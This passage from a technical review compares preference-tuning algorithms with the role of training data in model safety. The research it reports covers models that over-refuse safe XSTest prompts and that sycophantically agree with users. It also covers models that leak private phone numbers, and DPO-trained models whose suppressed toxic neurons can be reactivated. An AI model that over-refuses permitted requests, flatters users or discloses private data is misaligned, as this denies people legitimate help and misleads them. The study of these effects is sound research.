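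A typical privacy prompt lists several people's phone numbers, says that phone numbers are private, and then asks for one of them. Li and colleagues suggest that helpfulness comparisons teach a model to do whatever the user last asked, which here means giving out the number.

### A habit of saying yes

Li and colleagues similarly suspect that the stereotype result arises because the helpfulness data make models sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user. If so, this could also explain the one clear improvement, which was on the moral test. In the stereotype test, the model answers yes or no to whether it agrees with a statement. In the moral test, it answers yes or no to whether an action is wrong, and the right answer is "yes" for all 983 actions. A model that simply said yes more often would therefore look both more prejudiced and more ethical. Adding innocent actions to the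 moral test, such as returning a lost wallet, would show whether the models had learned anything about morals.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) later checked whether human preference data reward agreement. They graded 18,060 examples from HH-RLHF in which the user made a claim. The preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of them and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 14.5 points when the user's claim was factual and correct, but only 3.4 when it was a mistaken claim about morals or relationships. The preference for agreement is therefore stronger where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the sycophancy explanation.

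Comparing the chosen responses with the rejected ones doesn't refute this explanation, though, because most of the rise in stereotyping came during SFT, which uses only the chosen responses. How agreeable those responses are in themselves matters at that stage, and the comparison can't measure that.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using a language model as the judge. They picked values that seemed likely to make the judge reward flattery, such as empathy and social harmony, and compared scoring instructions that stressed a value with instructions that played it down. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement differed by about 3 points. Li's stereotype scores rose by more than 40 points on a different test, so a slight bias toward agreement in the reward signal seems too weak to explain that increase.

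The test requires the model to repeat the correct option, and imitating chatty dialogue may have made the tuned models worse at following this format. That could also explain some of the fall in measured truthfulness. Li and colleagues report how often the base models repeated any option at all (91.8% for the smallest, 100% for Llama-7B), but not how often the tuned models did.

The Tülu results also suggest that SFT is the cause. Those models had gone through SFT on other data, and training on the HH-RLHF pairs then raised their truthfulness scores under both PPO and DPO.

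### What the Anthropic data teach about toxicity

Li and colleagues tested toxicity with about 1,200 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, chosen because they tend to lead to toxic continuations. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored each continuation from 0 to 1. The trend was the same with harmless openings and with instructions to be rude.

They then ran the same classifier over the training data, and it scored 5.7% of the chosen responses and 8.6% of the rejected ones above 0.5. SFT teaches the model to imitate the chosen responses, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO then push the model away from the rejected responses, which are somewhat more toxic on average, and this roughly reverses the increase in toxicity from SFT.

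The second push could not have been strong, because at most 14.3% of pairs contain a highly toxic response. That maximum assumes that no pair contains two. A model can learn little about severe toxicity from the labels on the other pairs, whichever algorithm trains it.

Many chosen responses are bad because of how Anthropic collected the data. For the helpful part, about 73% of the dataset, crowdworkers asked a model for advice and picked the better of two replies. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful of the two, using no set definition of harm. The other reply became the chosen response, however bad it was.

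In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of these chosen "harmless" conversations. They judged 43.7% to be harmful, and another 44.5% to be harmless only because the model failed to give a sensible answer. The remaining 11.8% contained a proper refusal or a useful explanation. These judgements are fairly subjective. When the team labelled 400 conversations a second time, agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although the totals for each category barely changed.

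They also trained three older models on different parts of the dataset, using SFT followed by DPO each time. The models trained only on the helpful part refused at most 1.4% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Those trained on the full dataset refused between 44% and 63%, but they also refused between 16% and 34% of the safe prompts, up from almost none. Some of the new "refusals" were apologies for not understanding the question, as one would expect from the chosen responses.

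Refusal rates also varied by the group mentioned. GPT-2 Large, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of harmless questions that mentioned African Americans and 30% of those that mentioned young people. Removing every training prompt with an identity term lowered refusal rates for nearly all groups. This is a large effect of data composition with the algorithm fixed, but the change in data also affected the SFT stage, so the effect can't be attributed to the preference pairs alone.

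### Tracing a change back to training examples

To find out which examples were responsible, Li and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence(train, test) = −∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(train)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises the loss fastest. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. A negative influence means counting the training example more heavily in training would lower the test loss.

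Each test example was also a pair, made of the model's answer after a given training step and its answer before that step. A training example therefore scores highly if it pushes the model in the direction it actually moved. H has a row and a column for every weight, so it is far too large to compute for these models. The team instead used an approximation called DataInf on a compressed version of the weight changes.

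The scores can help identify which examples to inspect. For a few conversations that Li and colleagues had picked out as likely causes, the scores mostly matched human intuition. But the scores estimate the effect of slightly changing an example's weight in training, and removing thousands of examples is a much larger change. Li and colleagues also defend the approximation by arguing that their losses are convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global minimum. The losses are convex in the model's outputs but not in a neural network's parameters.

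We also can't tell from the scores whether PPO or DPO made better use of an example, because they describe the language model for DPO but the reward model for PPO. The method can't trace an example's influence through reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues also divide every score by the largest one in its group, so one extreme example shrinks the average. For truthfulness in Pythia 6.9B, the average contribution during SFT was only 0.021, even though SFT caused most of the fall in truthfulness across the models.

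A better test of the method is to plant errors and check whether it finds them. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, flipped 4% to 7% of the labels in samples of 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs to favour long or sycophantic responses. Influence scores from a reward model detected the flipped labels better than GPT-4o did. In the original data, human annotators agreed that 47 of 100 flagged pairs were mislabelled. The method needed a separate validation set for each kind of bias, so it can detect only the kinds that someone has already thought to look for.

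Li and colleagues did not retrain any model without the suspect examples. Work on PPO comes closer, with the policy's own responses as the training examples. In *RL-IF* (2026), an influence-based method made PPO reduce toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training on GPT-Neo 2.7B, an older open model. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) used the same base model, and both papers took the reward from a toxicity classifier. The choice of responses can evidently matter within a single algorithm, but these experiments used no human preference pairs.

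### How much the match between PPO and DPO proves

The similar results for PPO and DPO on stereotypes and truthfulness are weak evidence about the algorithms, because most of the change had already happened in the SFT model from which both started. Privacy leakage is a better test because it rose mainly in the last step, under both algorithms. On these preference pairs, neither DPO's simpler loss nor PPO's use of newly generated responses prevented the model from learning to leak private information from the data.

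Li and colleagues used only one dataset, so their results can't show whether data matter more than the algorithm.

Their settings may also have masked real differences between the algorithms. They took recommended values from existing software, and for the two largest models the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) was 2 × 10⁻⁸ at every stage. Chehbouni and colleagues tuned DPO on the same dataset, with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and settled on 1 × 10⁻⁶, which is fifty times as high. Larger models usually need smaller updates, but this is a big gap, and two algorithms that barely change a model will give similar results even if one is better. The models did change somewhat, since their output became more predictable at each stage.

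The reward model was also mediocre. It picked the response people preferred in 69% of unseen pairs, where chance is 50%. With a more accurate reward model, PPO might have done better than DPO, or worse if the pairs themselves encourage harmful behaviour.

Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models. The direction of the privacy result may well hold, but current assistants get much more training on refusals and factual accuracy than these four models did, so their numbers will probably be different.

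### Pairs made for toxicity

If HH-RLHF did little to reduce toxicity because few of its pairs concern it, pairs that focus on toxicity should reduce it more. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) built 24,576 such pairs for GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model. The prompts were sentences from Wikipedia. The chosen response was the model's ordinary continuation, and the rejected one came from the same model while a steering technique pushed it towards insults and swearing.

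DPO stopped improving after about 6,000 of these pairs. On the difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the average Perspective toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, with little harm to the model's general command of English. Li's models trained on about 100,000 pairs and ended up roughly as toxic as they began. The tests differ a little, since Li counted the worst of five continuations, and Lee's model skipped SFT. Lee's model was also small, but that does not explain the different results. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of pairs on four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and DPO cut toxicity by 50% to 62%.

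PPO also works when its reward targets toxicity. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports that the average worst-case toxicity of GPT-2 Large was 0.385 before training, 0.218 after PPO and 0.180 after DPO. The methods come from different earlier papers, so the difference between PPO and DPO may not be due to the algorithm. That difference is also much smaller than the reduction each method achieved by training on a signal about toxicity.

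Such pairs are also easy to make. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) uses a toxic sentence as the rejected response and a rewritten version of it as the chosen one.

### What DPO leaves inside the model

Lee and colleagues also studied how DPO made GPT-2 less toxic. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's internal representation of the text, scaled by how strongly it fires. Some of these vectors make swear words and insults more likely. DPO barely changed those vectors, but small changes across many earlier neurons shifted the representation so that the neurons that add them fired less. When the team multiplied the weights that trigger just seven of these neurons by ten, toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO.

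Yang and colleagues found that the toxic neurons account for only a small part of DPO's effect. When they set those neurons in each original model to their post-DPO activity and changed nothing else, they reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the effect, depending on the model. The rest came from slight shifts across all the neurons, with a little over half moving away from toxicity and the others towards it. The analysis treats toxicity as a single direction inside the model, and a trial with several directions on GPT-2 Medium gave much less clear-cut results.

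*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compared DPO guided by an ordinary text classifier with DPO guided by probes, simple detectors that read the model's internal activity. Both substantially lowered toxicity from a rate of 0.23, but toxicity stayed easier to detect inside the model after training with probes than after training with the classifier.

These studies cover only DPO. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty keeps DPO's changes small and scattered. PPO normally has the same penalty, so it may well leave the toxic neurons in place too.

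### A wider gap with GRPO

In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) found a bigger difference between algorithms than Li did. They trained Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, on about 21,000 prompts designed to draw out bias. For DPO, they used a variant called IPO, which limits how far training can push apart the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The table gives average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts and on BOLD, a set of prompts about race, gender and religion.

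| Training | RealToxicityPrompts | BOLD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0282 | 0.0293 |
| PPO | 0.0262 | 0.0268 |
| Online DPO | 0.0261 | 0.0290 |
| Offline DPO (IPO) | 0.0234 | 0.0222 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 0.0242 | 0.0243 |
| GRPO, groups of 4, alternative reward model | 0.0223 | 0.0219 |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 0.0198 | 0.0140 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.0115 | 0.0124 |

GRPO with groups of four lowered toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts by 30%, compared with 17% for offline DPO and 7% for PPO, and its lead over both was statistically significant. GRPO also did best on BBQ, a test of stereotyping in which the right answer is that the question can't be answered. PPO did better than DPO on that test. None of the three lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA.

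But GRPO's lead over DPO depends heavily on the reward model. With a different reward model, GRPO's advantage on BOLD shrank from 0.0082 to 0.0003. DPO and the reward model also learned from different judgements, DPO from ready-made pairs and the reward model from separate ratings of sentences.

PPO and GRPO used the same prompts and reward model, which makes that comparison cleaner. But GRPO sampled four responses per prompt and PPO only one. When GRPO sampled two, its lead over PPO on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.0064 to 0.0020. PPO's value model also barely improved during training. Reddy and colleagues take this as a sign that PPO is poorly suited to subjective tasks, but it could also mean that PPO needed different settings, since all the methods started with the same learning rate.

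Repeating the experiment on Llama 3.2 3B leaves the same doubt. GRPO lowered toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.0368 to 0.0276, while DPO lowered it only to 0.0352 and PPO raised it slightly to 0.0379. All three made the model worse on BBQ. Reddy and colleagues blame the training data, in which fewer than 1,000 prompts resembled that test.

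## Comparing the DPO variants under equal conditions

For their offline runs, Reddy and colleagues used IPO, one of more than twenty losses proposed as improvements on DPO. Researchers who introduce a loss usually report a gain over DPO, but they often search widely for the new method's best settings while running the older methods on defaults. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) criticize this practice in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*.

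Several groups have since trained the same models on the same preference pairs with many different losses. When they tune the settings for each loss properly, the best-known losses perform similarly. Such studies can show that the choice of loss has a small effect, but because they keep the data fixed, they can't show whether the choice of data has a large one.

### Four losses and the problems they address

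IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO modify parts of DPO. If h(y) = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) is the log-ratio of a response y, the DPO loss is −log σ( β·h(y⁺) − β·h(y⁻) ).

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) addresses overfitting, which Raheja and Pochhi trace to preferences that are all one way. Suppose every labeller prefers the warning about bleach to the cheerful yes. The Bradley–Terry model can match a 100% preference only with an infinite gap in reward, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the probabilities of the two answers move apart. IPO gives the gap a target instead:

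IPO loss = ( h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) − 1/(2β) )²

With β at 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5. The log-ratios in the earlier example were +2 and −3, a gap of 5, so the IPO loss is zero and the pair no longer changes the policy. DPO still has a loss of 0.47 and keeps widening the gap. If the gap were 8, IPO would shrink it back toward 5.

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) removes the need for pairs. Many products collect only a thumbs up or down on a single answer, and KTO can learn from that. Its name comes from the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In KTO the reference point is z, an estimate of β times the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model:

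KTO loss for a good response = λ⁺ · ( 1 − σ( β·h(y) − z ) )

KTO loss for a bad response = λ⁻ · ( 1 − σ( z − β·h(y) ) )

A developer could use a thumbs-down on the cheerful yes without having a better answer to pair it with. *GPO* (2025) explains that if the data do come in pairs, each answer in the pair contributes its own term to the loss. *SimPER* (2025) lists three settings to tune for this method, β and the two weights, whereas DPO has only β.

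Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model, which takes up memory and computing time during DPO training. Like length-normalized DPO, it divides by the length of each response:

SimPO loss = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) · log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) · log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

The ratio of the margin γ to β sets how much more likely the chosen response should be than the rejected one. At a ratio of 0.5, the typical token of the chosen response should be about 1.6 times as likely as the typical token of the rejected one. Without a reference model, the loss itself has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point.

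Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) also does without a reference model, and it merges SFT and preference tuning into one stage. Let p(y) be the response's average probability per token (the geometric mean), and odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y)). Then

ORPO loss = −log p(y⁺) − λ · log σ( log odds(y⁺) − log odds(y⁻) )

The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen response, which *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) describes as a replacement for the KL penalty. The second term compares the two responses. If p is 0.5 for the warning and 0.25 for the cheerful yes, the odds are 1 and 1/3, and the second term is 0.29λ.

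### Eight losses with the same search

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They trained models with eight losses using the same two stages, SFT and then preference tuning. For most of the losses, they tried at least six values of β with up to four learning rates. The work took about 651 GPU-days.

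The losses in the comparison fall into two kinds. DPO, IPO, SimPO and the second term of ORPO are pairwise, because they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise, because they raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's separately. KTO was not in the comparison, but it is also pointwise.

The table gives the best result for each loss. The summarization column shows the share of 500 Reddit posts on which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a reference summary. The AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length) and Arena-Hard columns show win rates on general requests after training on UltraFeedback. The math column shows average accuracy over six tests.

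| Loss | Kind | Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.1 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | Math, Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 35.6 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
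| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

On summaries, seven losses have win rates between 90% and 93%. With 500 posts, sampling error alone is more than a percentage point for each model, so these differences are too small to rank the losses. The task may also be too easy to separate them, since any kind of preference tuning raised the win rate by more than 50 points.

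On Llama 3.1 8B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, the pairwise losses averaged 27.7 and the pointwise ones 22.6, while the four pairwise losses were within 1.5 points of each other. If the distinction between pairwise and pointwise made no difference, the pairwise losses would take the top four places by chance one time in 70. Mistral 7B, from another model family, showed the same split. To check that lucky settings did not explain the result, Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged the three best runs of each loss on Llama 3.1 8B, and the groups still did not overlap.

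So the loss matters here, by about five points on AlpacaEval 2. But plain DPO is already in the better group, and none of the other pairwise losses reliably improves on it.

Earlier papers found much larger differences. In one comparison in *SimPO* (2024), SimPO scored 22.0 on AlpacaEval 2, IPO 14.4 and ORPO 12.2. After the equal search on Llama 3.1 8B, the same three losses scored within 0.6 points of each other. The models differ, but the gap is most likely smaller because IPO and ORPO had good settings this time. *SimPO* itself reports that many DPO variants show no advantage over DPO.

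A single setting, β, made a large difference to ASFT. The original version has no β, which is the same as fixing it at 1. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added β and searched for a good value, ASFT's win rate on summaries rose by 43.4 points, from about 44% to 87.2%. ORPO, which also lacked β, gained 7.0 points. On AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B model, ASFT gained 8.3 points and ORPO 3.5. Someone who tested only the original ASFT would have concluded that it hardly works, although most of the problem was the missing β.

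Training in a single stage also hurt ORPO's performance. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, which used UltraFeedback for both SFT and preference training, one-stage ORPO scored 14.8 on AlpacaEval 2. Running SFT first and then training with only ORPO's comparison term raised the score to 24.1, slightly above DPO's 23.4.

### Why pairwise losses win at intermediate difficulty

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the split to how each kind of loss treats the overall level of the scores. Suppose the policy gives the warning a score of 5 and the cheerful yes a score of 3. The order is right, though both scores are high. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference of 2, so adding 10 to both scores would not change it. It pushes the warning up and the cheerful yes down with equal and small force, σ(−2) = 0.12.

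ASFT treats the two responses separately:

ASFT loss = −log σ( s(y⁺) ) − log σ( −s(y⁻) ), where s(y) = β · log odds(y)

ASFT pushes the warning up with force 1 − σ(5), or 0.007, and the cheerful yes down with force σ(3), or 0.95. Although the pair is already in the right order, ASFT pushes the rejected answer down about eight times as hard as the pairwise loss does. Most of that push lowers the general level of scores for this prompt, which Gorbatovski and colleagues call prompt bias. The pushes from a pairwise loss on a prompt always sum to zero, whereas those from a pointwise loss almost never do.

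Their argument then depends on capacity, meaning how much a model can learn from the data. On an easy task, a model has enough capacity to correct the levels and still get the order right, so pointwise and pairwise losses both do well. On a very hard task, it has too little capacity for either, and both losses do equally badly. On tasks of intermediate difficulty, a pointwise loss uses capacity on levels that a pairwise loss would use on difficult pairs.

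To test this, they trained very small neural networks to score artificial responses, with 1,000 runs for each design. When the data contained no prompt bias, all the losses did equally well. They then introduced prompt bias by adding the same bonus to both responses on half the prompts. With one hidden unit, the losses still overlapped; with three, the pairwise losses were clearly ahead; and with more than four, the gap closed again. The pointwise losses removed more of the prompt bias, as the theory predicts.

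The team also tested two other ways of scoring responses, using each in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. These comparisons provide the cleanest evidence from real models because only the form of the loss and its tuned settings differed within each one. With AlphaPO's score, the pairwise form led on mathematics by 0.2 points on Qwen 2.5 7B and 2.4 points on the 14B model. With a score from another DPO variant, it led by 0.3 and 0.9 points, respectively.

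I would be more cautious about the role of difficulty.

Gorbatovski and colleagues classify summarization with the 3B model as easy, UltraFeedback with the 8B model as intermediate, and UltraFeedback with the 3B model as hard, but they have no measure of difficulty that could classify the tasks before seeing the results. Their account implies that the gap on UltraFeedback should close again for a large enough model. The gap on mathematics was still widening at 14 billion parameters, the largest size they tested.

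### Seventeen algorithms and a fallible judge

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms, including both direct methods and reinforcement learning, in more than 3,500 runs. Every run started from a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that had gone through SFT for its task, either summarization on TL;DR or dialogue on HH-RLHF. For each algorithm, they tried three values for each of three settings. A 7-billion-parameter judge model then compared the best model from each algorithm with the SFT model on 200 prompts. The table shows some of the win rates.

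| Algorithm | TL;DR | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |
| Deep Q-network | 35% | 42% |

REINFORCE is a simple reinforcement learning method from 1992, and the deep Q-network is best known for learning to play Atari games. The best and worst algorithms on HH-RLHF are 27 points apart, a far larger gap than in the study of eight losses. Much of this gap comes from algorithms that few developers would consider for a language model.

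The version of DPO that ranked high here collects new preferences during training. Its result therefore reflects both the DPO loss and the fresh responses, so we can't infer from it how well ordinary offline DPO would have done.

The judge's accuracy, which Spangher and colleagues put at 70%, is a bigger problem. If its errors fall at random, a model that truly wins 80% of comparisons will appear to win only 62%, and a true gap of ten points will shrink to four. With 200 prompts, sampling error adds about seven points either way. DPO's ten-point lead over PPO on HH-RLHF is barely larger than chance could produce in a single comparison, and the table allows more than a hundred such comparisons. The study is good evidence that deep Q-networks are a poor choice, but weak evidence for any ranking of the leading methods.

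The searches were also narrow. Most algorithms did best at the lowest learning rates tested, so lower rates might have helped some of them. Although the paper lists IPO among the consistently strong algorithms, IPO hardly beat the SFT model on HH-RLHF.

### Twenty losses on school mathematics

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Xiaoyi Li (2026) ran the largest test limited to DPO variants. Li trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters with DPO and 19 variants, five times each, and changed only the loss and its settings. The preference pairs were built from the model's own attempts at the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

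DPO solved 49.8% of the test problems on average. ORPO did best with 53.9%, and SimPO did worst with 38.2%. Making nineteen comparisons with DPO raises the risk that a variant will look better by chance, so Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. ORPO's lead had a p-value of 1.3%, above the corrected threshold of 0.26%. Only SimPO's score was significantly different from DPO's.

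That is weak evidence that the variants are equal. Li estimates that five runs per loss could usually detect a difference of one point, yet ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the spread of DPO's results suggests that the test would reliably detect only gaps of about six points or more. It is also unclear how independent the five runs were. Li found that a software fault had kept the random seed from changing the order of the training data, and for 12 of the 20 losses, the final training loss was identical in all five runs.

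SimPO's settings probably contributed a lot to its last place. Li set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5, a γ-to-β ratio of 5. Gorbatovski and colleagues cite a recommended ratio of 0.5. At a ratio of 5, the typical token of the chosen response would have to be nearly 150 times as likely as that of the rejected one to meet the margin. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for mathematics on Qwen 2.5 models, the best β was 20, or 200 times Li's value. Li did not tune each variant separately, reasoning that practitioners rarely do.

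### A ranking that reverses with model size

Li's most striking result comes from training models of several sizes on the same problems. The table gives their GSM8K accuracy. The strict score counts a correct answer only if it is in a set format, while the lenient score counts one found anywhere in the text.

| Training | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
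| None | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | not reported |
| SFT | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| GRPO | 58.0 | not run | not run | not run |

SimPO goes from worst at 1.5 billion parameters to best at 7 billion, and SFT falls from the top of the offline methods to the bottom. If this held generally, small experiments would be useless for choosing an algorithm for a large model.

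But SimPO's first place depends on the scoring rule. On the lenient score it drops to fourth, behind DPO, IPO and KTO. Format accounts for an even larger gap between the scores at 3 billion parameters, where the untrained model gets 10.7% on the strict score and 62.9% on the lenient one. In both cases the strict score partly measures whether a model writes its answer in the expected format, which is separate from mathematical ability.

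The 7B results also amount to one run per loss, because the seed fault made the repeats identical. SimPO's strict lead over DPO is 2.0 points, but when Li fixed the fault and trained the 3B model twice with DPO, the two runs differed by 4.0 points.

Another possible cause is LoRA, which uses less compute than full training because it adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Li used it only at 7B. In a check at 3B, LoRA and full training differed little for SFT, DPO or SimPO, so LoRA is an unlikely explanation, but nobody ran full training at 7B to settle the question.

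Settings are a more plausible cause. Li kept the same learning rate, β and γ at every size. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained five Qwen3 models with DPO alone and found that the best settings change with size. They ranked nine combinations of learning rate and β by chat quality. The rankings agreed fairly well between the 0.6B and 1.7B models, and among the 4B, 8B and 14B models, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. Settings that suit a small model can therefore be among the worst for a large one. Similarly, the ranking of two losses with fixed settings could reverse as models grow, even if both would perform equally well after tuning.

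Other studies don't reproduce Li's ranking. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight losses on Qwen 2.5 7B, using different mathematics data from Li's, and SimPO had the lowest GSM8K score, 78.9% against 83.0% for DPO. In *PORT* (2024), which also tuned each loss separately on shared data, DPO reached 58.9% on GSM8K, IPO 56.4%, ORPO 55.4% and KTO 54.6%. DPO therefore beat ORPO by 3.5 points in *PORT* but lost to it by 4.1 in Li's runs. *PORT* cites *Insights into Alignment* (2024) as finding the same advantage for DPO on a range of tasks, but Gorbatovski and colleagues note that *Insights into Alignment* kept β fixed.

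### Small differences away from the training task

Li also tested the 1.5B models on problems unlike the ones in training. The best and worst of five methods differed by 0.54 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 19.3 points on GSM8K. On three tests of general reasoning, the gap between the best and worst of six methods was 0.47 points. Li concludes that the algorithm matters mainly on the task the model was trained for.

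We can't conclude much about the algorithms from the general tests, because training barely changed the scores. The untrained model averaged 59.3%, and the trained ones ranged from 59.0% to 59.5%.

The choice of algorithm can affect safety even when the preference data were not chosen to teach it. In the Tülu 2.5 experiments, training on Chatbot Arena votes lowered the safety score about twice as much under DPO as under PPO. Similar scores across algorithms on commonsense questions after mathematics training are therefore no reason to expect similar scores on harmful requests after preference tuning. A program can also check answers in mathematics, whereas the main difficulty with harmlessness is often deciding which response is better.

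Li ranks the factors by effect, with about 50 points for model size, 10 for the broad type of training, 9 for online versus offline training and 1 for the loss. The figure for size includes everything that made the larger Qwen models better before Li trained them. The figure for the loss looks too low, since DPO, IPO and KTO alone differed by 3.2 points at 1.5B and 3.6 at 7B. The order may still be right, but it omits preference data because Li never varied them.

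### Equal at their best, unequal on average

A developer who can do only a few training runs cares more about the result a loss is likely to give than the best result it can give. Ahrabian and colleagues measured both for DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO. They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, tested it on prompts from HH-RLHF, and used a separate reward model to judge the responses. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU-hours.

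At their best settings, DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO scored almost the same, and DPO won 47.5% of direct comparisons with SimPO. With settings at the 75th percentile of each method's runs, DPO's share fell to 44.3%. Many DPO runs hardly improved on the SFT model. SimPO and length-normalized DPO did better than DPO on average across the whole search, and at their best settings their answers were also shorter, by 23% and 16% respectively.

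SimPO's small lead may overstate its advantage, because its two special settings gave 24 combinations to try, compared with five values of β for DPO and six for length-normalized DPO. This study is the most relevant of these to safety, since its training pairs concern harm as well as helpfulness. But the judge gave one score for overall quality, so a model could have become more helpful and less safe without the results showing it.

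The choice of DPO settings can also matter more than whether to do preference tuning at all. Mahadik and colleagues rated their models on the Elo scale, which converts win rates into points. On the 4B model, the best DPO setting gained 176 points over SFT, enough to win 73% of comparisons with it. The best and worst settings were 295 points apart, which corresponds to an 84.5% win rate, and the worst ones scored below the SFT model. All these runs used the same loss, model and data. Each setting had only one run, so some of the gap is noise, but noise seems unlikely to account for most of it.

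The best setting also depends on the benchmark. The same 4B model scored best on chat benchmarks with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, but scored best on tests of knowledge and reasoning with a rate five times as high. Many developers watch the loss on held-out preference pairs during training, but it predicted both kinds of score poorly. At 0.6B, the setting with the lowest held-out loss gave the worst chat results.

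However, tuning each loss equally need not take a prohibitive amount of compute. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings already resembled the final one, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90 depending on model size. Researchers comparing losses could drop most of the poor settings at that point and use the saved compute for repeated runs with different seeds, which nearly all of these studies lack.

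### When the data change too

A few of these experiments also varied the data, and their results suggest that a ranking of losses from one dataset may not hold on another. In the study by Spangher and colleagues, IPO tied with DPO on TL;DR but trailed it by 18 points on HH-RLHF. The two tasks differ in more than their data, and the judge was unreliable, but a gap that large would be surprising if the losses ranked the same everywhere.

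Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of SFT data used before preference tuning, from 1% to 100% of about 208,000 conversations. With around 10% of the data, all eight losses reached at least 95% of their full-data score on AlpacaEval 2. Below 5%, DPO and IPO did better than the losses without a reference model. The choice of loss therefore mattered more when SFT data were scarce. The preference pairs stayed the same throughout, so these results don't show how much their quality matters.

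Mahadik and colleagues repeated their search with UltraFeedback instead of Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a newer dataset from the Allen Institute, and kept the same SFT models and tests. On the 0.6B model, the same setting came first on both datasets, but on the 8B and 14B models, the setting that came first of nine on Dolci came last on UltraFeedback. Researchers who change the dataset but keep the same settings can therefore mistake a badly chosen learning rate for bad data, just as those who change the loss can mistake it for a bad loss.

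## How the preference pairs are built

Several groups have kept the loss fixed, usually at DPO, and varied the preference pairs. They changed who wrote the responses, how much the two responses differed in quality, and which pairs stayed in the dataset. These choices can change safety scores by tens of percentage points, but they usually change general benchmark scores by only a few. Pairs that work well with one loss can also work badly with another.

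### Who writes the responses

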